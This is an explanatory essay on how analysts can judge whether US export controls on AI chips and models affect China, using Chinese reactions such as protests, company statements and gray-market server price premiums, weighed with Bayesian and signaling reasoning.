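# Judging whether AI chip and model restrictions work from the target's reactions

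## The restrictions and what it means for them to bite

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Later rules added a type of memory that the chips need and, most recently, computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, called export controls. Sellers need a license before shipping, and by default BIS refuses licenses for the strongest chips.

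People disagree about whether the controls work. Outsiders do not know how many restricted chips China holds, and nobody can observe how China would have developed without the rules. So analysts look at whether China's government protests or retaliates, what traders charge for smuggled chips, whether Chinese AI companies ration their services, and how fast those companies switch to Chinese hardware. To use any of this as evidence, analysts need to know what the rules cover and what effects a successful rule would have.

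### The chips and their memory

AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that training and running a model both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. GPUs are far better at this than ordinary processors. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its A100 dates from 2020 and its H100 from 2022. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has faster memory, and the B300 is a top chip of 2025 and 2026. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China.

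Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubles every 1.43 years on 16-bit calculations, a format common in AI. At that pace, the best chip on sale becomes about four times faster in three years. A fixed limit on chip speed set in 2023 therefore keeps buyers much further behind the best chips in 2026 than it did at first.

A chip's usefulness depends on how quickly it gets data as well as how quickly it calculates. Processors often sit idle waiting for data, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait. Manufacturers stack several layers of memory, connect them with tiny vertical wires, and place the stack right beside the processor. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, this raised the flow of data from 25 gigabytes per second with conventional memory to 3,350 with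 modern HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip and that three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) make 97% of it. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, has relied mainly on stacks it bought from Samsung. HBM is attractive to control because no AI chip of any consequence works without it and its few suppliers are all in the United States or an allied country.

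### What the rules cover, and since when

The first rules came on October 7, 2022. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified them on the grounds that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. The rules covered both finished chips and the tools for making them, so that China could not simply make the chips it could no longer buy.

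For chips, BIS relied on total processing performance, which is roughly operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, and on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. According to CSIS, the limit on exchange speed was 600 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia stayed within it by selling China versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, the A800 at 400 and the H800 at 300. BIS closed that route on October 17, 2023, with the package *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The package dropped the exchange-speed test, lowered the processing score at which a chip could come under control from 4,800 to 1,600, and added a measure of performance per area of silicon to catch small but efficient chips. It also extended the rules to 43 more countries to stop chips from reaching China indirectly.

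Under the 2023 package, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for these chips wherever it takes delivery. This requirement is important in later disputes about offshore data centers. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, dates it to November 2023, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of May 31, 2026 that it had never lapsed.

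BIS extended its restrictions to HBM on December 2, 2024. It also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other bodies to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that American firms may not supply without a license (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

The US both tightened and loosened its restrictions in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. By April 16 the government had also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025) reported that day a researcher's view that the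 step was overdue. The government reversed the block before the end of the year. Phenomenal World (2025) credited the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that China's dependence on American chips served American interests. The government also agreed to take a share of Nvidia's revenue, an arrangement that Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* counts as part of a significant loosening.

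In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, meaning those with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under its strict conditions, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, on paper, the change still cut the performance gap between controlled chips and those open to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

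The change on paper led to few deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent in August 2026. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped without giving a reason.

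The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for chips that serve Chinese-headquartered customers through large data centers anywhere in the world. In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| In effect from | What it restricts or allows | Position in December 2026 |
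|---|---|---|
| October 7 to 21, 2022, in phases | Advanced chips, supercomputers, chipmaking tools | In force, with later amendments |
| November 17, 2023 | More chips, more countries, Chinese-owned firms abroad | In force, with later amendments |
| December 2, 2024 (some parts December 31) | HBM, further tools, 140 listed entities | In force |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20 to China | Reversed in 2025 |
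| May 15, 2025, for most duties | AI Diffusion Rule, including model weights | Not enforced, now mostly rescinded |
| January 15, 2026 | Allows H200 sales case by case | Policy stands, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote access for Chinese-headquartered firms | In force |

Restrictions on models work differently from those on chips. No general licensing rule for models remains now that the weights control is gone, although the government issued a directive on the models of the American developer Anthropic in June 2026. Developers do most of the daily work of keeping Chinese users out. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and they enforce this through their terms of service and by closing accounts. A company can change such a policy within hours and without a notice in the Federal Register, which makes it harder to date the change and match a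 reaction to it.

### Who reacts

Different actors within China react differently to the restrictions. The central government wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology and is willing to let Chinese companies face temporary shortages to do so. It has withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200 even though, according to Reuters, those companies face growing demand for computing power. A ministry also negotiates with Washington over tariffs, minerals and other issues, so its statements about chips may mainly reflect those negotiations.

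AI companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek want the best hardware they can get soon and at an acceptable price. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips; AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites the remark. He was well placed to know, but he also had a motive to say so, since an entrepreneur who blames a foreign ban has an excuse for any delay. State-owned telecom companies, by contrast, may buy chips because Beijing has made data centers a national priority, whether or not they have customers for them.

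Chinese chipmakers both lose and gain from the restrictions. Huawei and its manufacturing partner, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), lose when the US restricts tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but gain when it keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market. When Huawei says its chips are now good enough, it is therefore partly trying to sell them. Brokers who buy restricted chips in one country and move them to another owe their profit to the restrictions. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) mentions one company suspected of this trade, Megaspeed International in Singapore. Brokers have a strong incentive to emphasize scarcity to buyers while hiding how many chips they actually move.

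Because their interests differ so much, a ministry can protest a rule in the same week that an AI company stays silent about it and a trader raises prices, so one party's reaction can't be taken to represent the others'.

### Four effects that go by one name

A restriction bites when it leaves the target, the country whose access it limits, with less computing power or model access, higher costs, or longer delays than it would otherwise have had. In much of the public argument, people use "bite" or a similar word for at least four separate effects.

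Higher cost is the easiest effect to bring about. Smuggled chips carry a markup, detours through third countries take time, and even a licensed H200 incurs a 25% American tariff when it passes through the United States on its way from the factory in Taiwan to China. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an expert named Sanders, who calls the controls effective despite smuggling because they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development.

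Saying that the controls leave a buyer with less computing power is a stronger claim than saying they raise prices, because a buyer with enough money can pay more and still get just as many chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes the gap in computing power as the proper test of the controls, because chips are only a means to AI. The United States does seem to be well ahead, at least in chip quality. In *AI American Dream*, David Feith, an advocate of controls, put Nvidia's leading products at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. He credits the controls with a significant part of that lead, but that claim needs separate evidence.

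BIS named slower model progress as an objective in 2024, when it spoke of slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare. A country with less computing power than its rival can still produce models that are just as good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a commentary from an American research institute, predicted in May 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States would still own far more chips, and more advanced ones. Two months later, the AI Frontiers assessment came to a similar view, that controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking and perhaps made it harder to serve models to large numbers of users, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of the models.

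Suppose, for example, that a Chinese company would have bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, but under the restriction it finds only 6,000, at $45,000 each. The restriction has bitten in two ways, raising the company's cost per chip by half and cutting its computing power by 40%. Training its next model takes 4,000 chips for three months, and it had planned to use the other 6,000 to run finished models for customers. It still gives 4,000 chips to training and finishes the planned model on schedule. The whole loss falls on customers, who are served by 2,000 chips instead of 6,000.

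The result depends on how many chips the training run needs. If it had needed 8,000 chips for three months, the same company would have had to use all 6,000 of its chips for four months, leaving none for customers. Even in the first case, the restriction may hold back the model after next, because laboratories also use spare chips for the experiments that lead to better methods, and because fewer customers bring in less money. A restriction can therefore have no effect on models in its first year but slow their development in the second.

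Of the four effects, a weaker military is the furthest removed from the restrictions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, combined two of the four when he said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities" (quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). Several steps separate the costs from the degraded capabilities, and each could fail. An army may need only a small number of chips for its most important uses, and a government that controls its economy can put the army first in line. Civilian companies would then bear nearly all of the shortage. Alternatively, the armed forces may depend on commercial models and would fall behind along with them. An analyst cannot distinguish these two situations using price data and rationing notices from AI companies.

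Commentators have confused the four before. *Hard Then, Harder Now* collects early press verdicts that the sanctions had "crippled", "kneecapped" or "decimated" Huawei. But in September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an SMIC-made processor well beyond what the controls were supposed to permit. The sanctions may still have cost Huawei a great deal, but the press had mistaken a high cost for a lasting loss of ability.

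### Why nobody can simply measure it

American enforcers cannot judge a rule directly by counting China's chips before and after it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that they lack the means to track AI chips at scale. Chinese companies also have strong reasons to keep their holdings secret, especially if they acquired chips illegally. Even for a model as closely studied as DeepSeek's V4, the training hardware is in dispute. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that several sources suggest a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips, but little more is publicly known.

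Stockpile estimates show how uncertain the numbers are. According to the AI Frontiers article on HBM, Chinese companies stockpiled about 6 million stacks from Samsung while Washington was still signaling that controls were coming, and 7 million more in the month between announcement and enforcement. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses eight stacks, so the article calculates that the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million chips. This assumes that every chip works, but for China's own HBM production, the same article assumes that only seven in ten finished chips do. Applying that rate, which is itself a guess, to the stockpile as well would lower the estimate by half a million chips, to 1.1 million.

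Stockpiles also delay the visible effects of restrictions. A company with two years of memory in a warehouse will show no distress in the first year of an HBM ban, and an analyst who looks then may conclude that the ban has failed. Counting chips can also be misleading, because some sit idle. The AI Frontiers assessment of July 2025 cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in badly run state-owned data centers. It raises the possibility, on evidence it calls weak, that the controls caused some of this waste by persuading Beijing that chips were precious and state firms that they should own some.

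The larger difficulty, even with a perfect count, is that bite is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule, and only what happened leaves records. The AI Frontiers assessment makes a serious attempt to reconstruct the missing case for chipmaking. In 2019, SMIC was about to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits, when American pressure led the Dutch government to block the sale. According to the assessment, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips with that machine and others like it. Instead, the US commerce secretary estimated that Huawei would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had legally imported around a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. SMIC's order and the Dutch refusal are real events, but the later steps in the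 reconstruction depend on what SMIC and Beijing would have chosen to do.

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a defense of the controls from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that China's drive for technological self-reliance is older than the American rules. If so, some of the money now going into Chinese chips would have gone there anyway, so an observer cannot count all of it as a response to the controls, whether as evidence that they worked or that they backfired.

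The missing comparison matters most when interpreting DeepSeek's efficiency. In January 2025 the company drew worldwide attention with models it said it had trained with far less computing power than its American rivals. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took this as a sign that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected that reading a few weeks later, arguing that developers everywhere, including in the United States, keep making their models cheaper to train, and that scarcity is not needed to explain it.

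Suppose the company with 6,000 chips instead of 10,000 finds a method that halves the computing power a model requires, so its chips now do the work of 12,000. If it found the method only because chips were scarce, the restriction has left it better off, since it would otherwise have had 10,000 chips and no new method. If it would have found the method anyway, it would have had the equivalent of 20,000 chips, and the restriction still costs it 40% of its computing power. Every visible fact, including the number of chips and the quality of the model, is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from those facts whether the restriction helped or hurt the company. That depends on whether it would have found the method without the restriction.

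This is why analysts turn to reactions. A Chinese company knows its stock and plans, including what it would have bought without the rule, and it uses that knowledge when it decides what to pay for a smuggled server or whether to turn customers away. Some of those decisions leave traces that outsiders can find within days, long before any effect on models could show. An indicator is an observable reaction used as evidence in this way. It reflects some of what the company knows, along with any other concerns that shaped the decision.

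## Deciding whether a reaction is evidence

A reaction is evidence that a restriction works only if it is more likely when the restriction works than when it does not. People easily overlook how likely the reaction would be if the restriction were not working. Most reactions to a new rule are what one would expect from a country it has hurt, so anyone who already believes the rule works can count each of them as confirmation.

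In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) used the term "diagnosticity" for how well evidence helps an analyst tell which explanation is right. He gave the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is sick but poor evidence of which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause one. Similarly, a protest from Beijing is good evidence that Beijing dislikes a rule, but it may be poor evidence that the rule has left Chinese companies short of chips.

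### Comparing two probabilities

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer suggests taking one piece of evidence at a time and asking how probable it would be if each hypothesis were true. For a target's reaction, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that reaction if the restriction works, divided by its probability if the restriction doesn't work. A ratio above 1 favors the view that the restriction works, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the reaction isn't evidence either way.

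Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% is odds of 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4. The rule is then:

odds after the reaction = odds before the reaction × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

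These numbers are invented for illustration. An analyst starts with a 50% belief that the rule is working, then learns that China's government has protested against it. Beijing objects to nearly every American restriction, so she gives a protest a probability of 0.95 if the rule is working and 0.85 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, and her belief rises to 53%. Suppose she had instead learned that smuggled chips cost more than twice what they cost where they are sold freely. She gives this a probability of 0.7 if the rule is working and 0.2 if it is not. The ratio would be 3.5, and her belief would rise to 78%.

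| What the analyst learns | Probability if the rule bites | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing protests | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Beijing does not protest | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Premium above 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.50 | 78% |
| Premium of 2 or less | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 27% |

With these numbers, silence from Beijing would change the analyst's mind far more than a protest would. This is why Heuer urged analysts to look for missing evidence, citing the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. But silence is informative here only because it is rare, so the analyst will seldom see it.

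Two reasonable people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the rule works, because they started with different estimates. After learning of the premium, someone who started at 20% moves to 47%, while someone who started at 80% moves to 93%.

The probability of a reaction when the rule isn't working is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it has to cover every other possible cause. The analyst might have reached her 0.2 by assuming a one-in-four chance that Chinese customs officers have recently cracked down on smuggling for their own reasons. If they have, a premium above 2 has a probability of 0.5 even when the American rule isn't working. If they haven't, the probability is 0.1. The weighted average is 0.2. If she then learns that the crackdown did happen, the probability when the rule isn't working rises to 0.5, and the probability when it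 is working also rises, say to 0.8. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the same premium now raises her estimate of the chance that the rule is working only from 50% to 62%.

The ratio also depends on which effect the analyst is testing for. A premium above 2 is strong evidence that a rule raises costs, but much weaker evidence that it slows the development of Chinese models, because companies may pay the higher price and train the models on time. If such a premium has a probability of 0.7 when development slows and 0.6 when it does not, observing it raises a 50% belief in a slowdown to only 54%.

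These probabilities have to be judgments, because the United States has imposed only a handful of comparable restrictions and analysts still disagree about which of them worked. They are still useful for showing which judgment matters most. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions. If the analyst lowers the probability of a protest when the restriction doesn't bite from 0.85 to 0.75, her belief that it bites, after seeing a protest, rises only from 53% to 56%. If she raises the probability of a high premium when the restriction doesn't bite from 0.2 to 0.5, her belief after seeing one drops from 78% to 58%. She should therefore spend her time on the other causes of high prices and very little on the wording of protests.

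Heuer relied more on elimination than on arithmetic. He recommended making a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then provisionally keeping the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This works well when a single fact can rule out a hypothesis, but reactions to chip restrictions rarely do that. A company with a stockpile may show no distress at first, and a company the restrictions haven't affected may complain loudly. Since nearly every reaction is possible under both hypotheses, analysts have to judge how much more likely it is under one than the other.

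### Statements and costly acts

Scholars of international politics have long studied a similar problem: how one government can learn what another intends when the other may be lying. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) explains that Jervis's book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something an actor says or does to convey a message, and it may be easy to send whether or not the message is true. An index is behavior that observers trust because it is too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is.

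A ministry's statement about a chip rule is a signal in this sense. When a company pays double for a smuggled server, the purchase is an index, because the company wants the server and would prefer that nobody noticed. This is the main reason to give Chinese companies' purchases more weight than Chinese officials' statements.

An index is only as good as the observer's theory of what causes it, though. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival country. An observer who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat unrest as a warning of aggression, while one who rejects that theory will ignore it. Similarly, one analyst may take high prices for smuggled chips as a measure of scarcity, while another may think they mostly pay the smuggler for the risk of prison. Yarhi-Milo also reviewed more than 30,000 archival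 documents and intelligence reports on how American and British governments judged the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. She found that leaders sometimes relied on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, instead of costly actions, and that their existing beliefs shaped which actions they found credible.

A statement can be informative even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case with a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. It shows that if their interests differ, the sender will report only a range that contains the truth, never the exact figure.

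Suppose a Chinese company has lost some share of the computing power it planned to have, and an American official considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The official wants an accurate estimate, but the company wants him to overestimate the loss by 10 percentage points, hoping he will loosen the rule. He cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it, but he can believe a vaguer statement. For example, the company could say "small" if it has lost less than 30% and "large" if it has lost more. On hearing "small", the official estimates 15%, the middle of that range, and on hearing "large" he estimates 65%. If the company has lost exactly 30%, it wants him to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. If it has lost less, it does better by saying "small", and if it has lost more, it does better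 by saying "large", so it has no reason to lie.

If the company wanted him to overestimate by 25 points or more, he would learn nothing even from this rough message. Crawford and Sobel concluded that, in general, communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* add that the sender can reveal everything if both sides want exactly the same outcome, and that talk conveys no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

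In the model, the receiver knows which way the sender wants to mislead him. Outsiders often do not know this about a Chinese ministry. The ministry might want Washington to believe that a rule is causing great harm, so that it can demand something in return for tolerating the rule. Or it might want Washington to believe that the rule is useless and should be dropped. An official who does not know which of these the ministry wants cannot correct for the distortion.

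A threat can also be informative even when a government gives up nothing at the time to make it. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), points out that a threat over one issue can damage relations over many others, so a government that cares little about the issue has reason not to take that risk. By this reasoning, a protest that endangers a planned summit deserves more attention than a routine statement from a spokesman.

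Governments can also make their signals more credible by attaching a cost to them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to do this. A leader can tie his hands by making a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for abandoning, or he can sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method, though he acknowledged that this does not fit every real case. The cost may have to be large to have any effect. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), low-cost versions of both methods were no more credible to participants than costless ones, while high-cost versions were much more credible.

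Fearon's theory is about resolve, meaning how far a government is willing to go, and a government can show great resolve over a rule that has done it no harm. Suppose Beijing responds to a new chip rule by halting exports of a mineral, which costs its own mining companies $1 billion. This is good evidence that the halt is worth at least $1 billion to Beijing. It could be worth that much because the rule has crippled Chinese data centers, because Beijing wants leverage in tariff talks, or because it hopes to deter the next rule. Only the first reason would mean that the rule has done harm. It would also be a mistake to treat the lack of a visible reaction as proof that a rule is harmless, since a government may be willing to endure shortages for the sake of self-reliance.

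If a company pays $45,000 for a chip that would have cost it $30,000 without the rule, the extra $15,000 is itself part of the harm, whatever the company meant to convey. This makes the purchase different from a costly protest. The analyst still has to establish that the company actually paid that price and that this rule raised it.

### Four questions to ask of any reaction

Analysts can put most of this into practice with four questions:

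1. Would it happen anyway?
2. Who gains if we believe it?
3. What would it cost to fake?
4. Does it respond to this restriction or to something else?

Asking whether a reaction would happen anyway means estimating how likely it is when the rule has no practical effect. The best guide is past behavior. If a ministry has condemned each of the last ten American rules, including some that had no practical effect, its condemnation of the eleventh is almost no evidence that the rule works. The analyst should look for departures from the pattern, such as a more senior speaker than usual or a company that cancels an order it had already announced.

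Someone who gains from being believed may be trying to persuade an audience other than Washington. In an interview with McAlvany (2019), *Does Instant Twitter Diplomacy Change The Game*, Jervis described how hard it is to interpret a leader who takes a belligerent position to satisfy his own public. An angry Chinese statement about chips may be meant for Chinese citizens, and a Chinese company that talks about shortages may be addressing the officials who hand out subsidies.

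A motive to deceive matters less when deception is hard to carry out. A ministry can easily issue a misleading statement, and one trader can post a false price in a minute. Faking a high price for months, across many dealers and with real money changing hands, would take coordination and a large budget. Heuer suggested noting, for each piece of evidence, how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake it. However, faking is easier for some actors than for others. The Chinese state can pressure many companies at once, so ten companies that say the same thing may be following a single instruction.

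Dates and details usually show what a reaction responds to. A price rise that began a month before a rule was announced needs another explanation, unless word of the rule had leaked. It also helps to compare things the rule covers with similar things it does not. If a new rule restricts rented computing power but not chip sales, and rents and chip prices both rise by a third, a cause common to both markets is more likely than the rule. This comparison can mislead if buyers who can no longer rent buy chips instead, since the rule would then raise both prices.

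### Witnesses with something to sell

Much of the public evidence about the controls comes from people who make or lose money because of them. A chip seller that has lost Chinese customers gains if officials in Washington believe the controls have failed. If the seller would claim this with a probability of 0.95 when the controls have failed and 0.85 when they work, hearing the claim should lower a 50% belief that they work only to 47%. An admission that the controls were holding back its Chinese customers would count for much more, because it goes against the seller's interest. If the seller would admit this with a probability of 0.06 when the controls work and 0.02 when they have failed, the admission should raise the same 50% belief to 75%.

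A person's motive is a reason to give their word less weight, but it does not affect an argument or document that others can check. Jensen Huang's case for selling to China could be correct even though Nvidia stood to gain from it. Readers also need to know what a seller means by saying the controls have failed. The seller may mean that the controls encourage Chinese competitors, which would seriously harm the United States even if Chinese AI companies were desperately short of chips at the time.

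Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) places statements on a scale between cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, and verifiable claims, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A seller's opinion of export policy is close to cheap talk. The Chinese sales it reports to investors are much closer to verifiable claims, because a listed company risks prosecution if it invents them. Even if the figures are accurate, a fall in official sales shows only that the seller lost business. Its former customers may have bought the same chips from smugglers.

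Brokers' quotes are harder to interpret, because a broker's incentives change with the audience. A broker may stress scarcity to a buyer, or advertise a low price to attract inquiries and raise it later. He may exaggerate to a journalist, since stories about scarcity are good for business, and he will tell the police that he has no chips. Suppose that three in ten quotes are inflated to above twice the free-market price, whatever the true price is. If the other seven follow the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of a quote above that level is 0.79 if the rule works and 0.44 if it does not. The likelihood ratio drops from 3.5 to 1.8, so the quote raises a 50% belief that the rule works to 64% instead of 78%. An invoice or payment record would be better evidence than a quote. If a broker claims a very high price and could easily prove it but does not, that is a reason to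 suspect that he was paid less.

Supporters of the controls have interests too. The officials who wrote a rule and the researchers who recommended it want it to look effective, so their reports of distress in China deserve the same scrutiny as a chip seller's reports that the controls are failing.

A statement can be useful evidence even when the speaker has a stake in the restrictions. When DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed the chip bans in 2024, he gained an excuse, but he also told customers and potential recruits that the company lacked something its American rivals had. Because that admission could hurt the company, his remark is somewhat better evidence than a ministry's complaint. It applies only to the rules in force when he spoke, so it can't help in judging a rule from 2025 or 2026.

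### When the target knows that analysts are watching

Chinese officials and companies can read American research on export controls, learn which reactions analysts rely on, and change those reactions. Jervis told McAlvany that states actively try to manipulate how others see them, and gave the Allied landings in Normandy as an example. Over a long period, the Allies made certain sources credible to the Germans, then used them to convince Hitler that the invasion would come at Calais. An adversary therefore gains the most by corrupting the sources that analysts have found reliable.

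A target may also pretend to be either weaker or stronger than it is. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a country on the brink of war that wants to look strong to get a better deal, but would rather look weak if fighting breaks out, so as to surprise its opponent. A strong country may therefore pretend to be weak. A Chinese company that gets all the chips it wants through a third country has a similar reason to feign weakness, because obvious success would encourage Washington to close the route. Another company may be badly short of chips and hide it from investors. An analyst who discounts every report of distress by the same amount will misjudge one of these companies.

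The effect of manipulation on the evidence depends on which companies change their behavior. Suppose that AI companies complain in public about a lack of chips with a probability of 0.6 if a rule constrains them and 0.2 if it does not. A complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Beijing tells companies to stop complaining, and half of those that would have complained obey, whether or not the rule constrains them. The probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but the ratio is still 3, so a complaint is as strong a piece of evidence as before. Silence becomes weaker evidence because censorship could now explain it. It used to lower a 50% belief that the rule constrains companies to 33%, and now lowers it only to 44%. If Beijing instead silenced only companies with real shortages, until the probability of a complaint was 0.2 in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and analysts could learn nothing from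 complaints or from silence.

Heuer advised analysts to think like the person planning the deception and consider that person's motive, means and opportunity, and what that person could gain or lose. He also warned against ruling out deception merely because no evidence of it had turned up. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. Heuer argued that they should have considered whether India was hiding its preparations and, if it was, whether they could expect to see any evidence of them.

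An analyst can also be too suspicious. If she believes that the controls work, she can treat visible distress as proof of harm and a lack of distress as proof of concealment, and then no reaction could change her mind. This breaks the rules of probability, because if distress raises her belief, its absence has to lower it, even if only slightly. Heuer recommended that analysts specify in advance which events would change their view, because that makes it harder to explain those events away later. For a chip rule, an analyst would write down, before the rule takes effect, how likely each reaction is if the rule works and how likely it is if the rule doesn't. If she wrote in October that a premium above 2 would be likely only if the rule worked, she would find it hard to argue in December that low prices show how well China is hiding the damage.

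## Reading gray-market chip prices

The price of smuggled chips in China can rise because export controls limit supply, but also because the chips cost more everywhere, Chinese demand has jumped, or Beijing has closed a legal route. Traders also quote prices that nobody pays. Commentators still often treat the price as a direct measure of how well the controls work. When a server with Nvidia's best chips approached $1 million in China in April 2026, Semafor wrote that soaring demand for it "underscores the toll" of Washington's restrictions on the Chinese tech industry.

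### Building the premium

Analysts divide the gray-market price by the price of the same item on the same date where anyone may buy it. This ratio, called the premium, removes the effect of worldwide price changes. A premium of 1 means Chinese buyers pay the same as everyone else, and a premium of 2 means they pay double. Analysts usually compare prices for a server with eight B300 chips, because traders deal in that unit.

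Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on April 30, 2026 that this server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 (roughly $570,000 at the exchange rate of the time) and about 7 million in April (roughly $1 million). The Standard of Hong Kong carried the report in full. Two of their four anonymous sources gave US prices of about $500,000 and $550,000 for the same dates. The Chinese price was therefore about 1.1 times the US price in late 2025 and 1.8 times in April.

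By June the price had passed 8 million yuan, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), found quotes in Shenzhen of more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on October 10. By early December the South China Morning Post was reporting about 22 million. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, gives the price as $3 million. US prices had also risen, to between $770,000 and $1.2 million, so the December price in China was 2.5 to 3.9 times the US price.

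| Date | Price in China | Source for the Chinese price | US price used | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | Pan and colleagues | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | Pan and colleagues | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | Tom's Hardware | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan | 财经杂志 | $550,000 | 4.1 |
| October 10, 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | 财经杂志 | $550,000 | 4.6 |
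| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 方 | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

The premium almost certainly didn't fall after October, although the last column shows a drop. The autumn rows use the $550,000 factory price that the magazine gave, while the December row uses higher US prices. At $550,000, the December premium would be 5.5.

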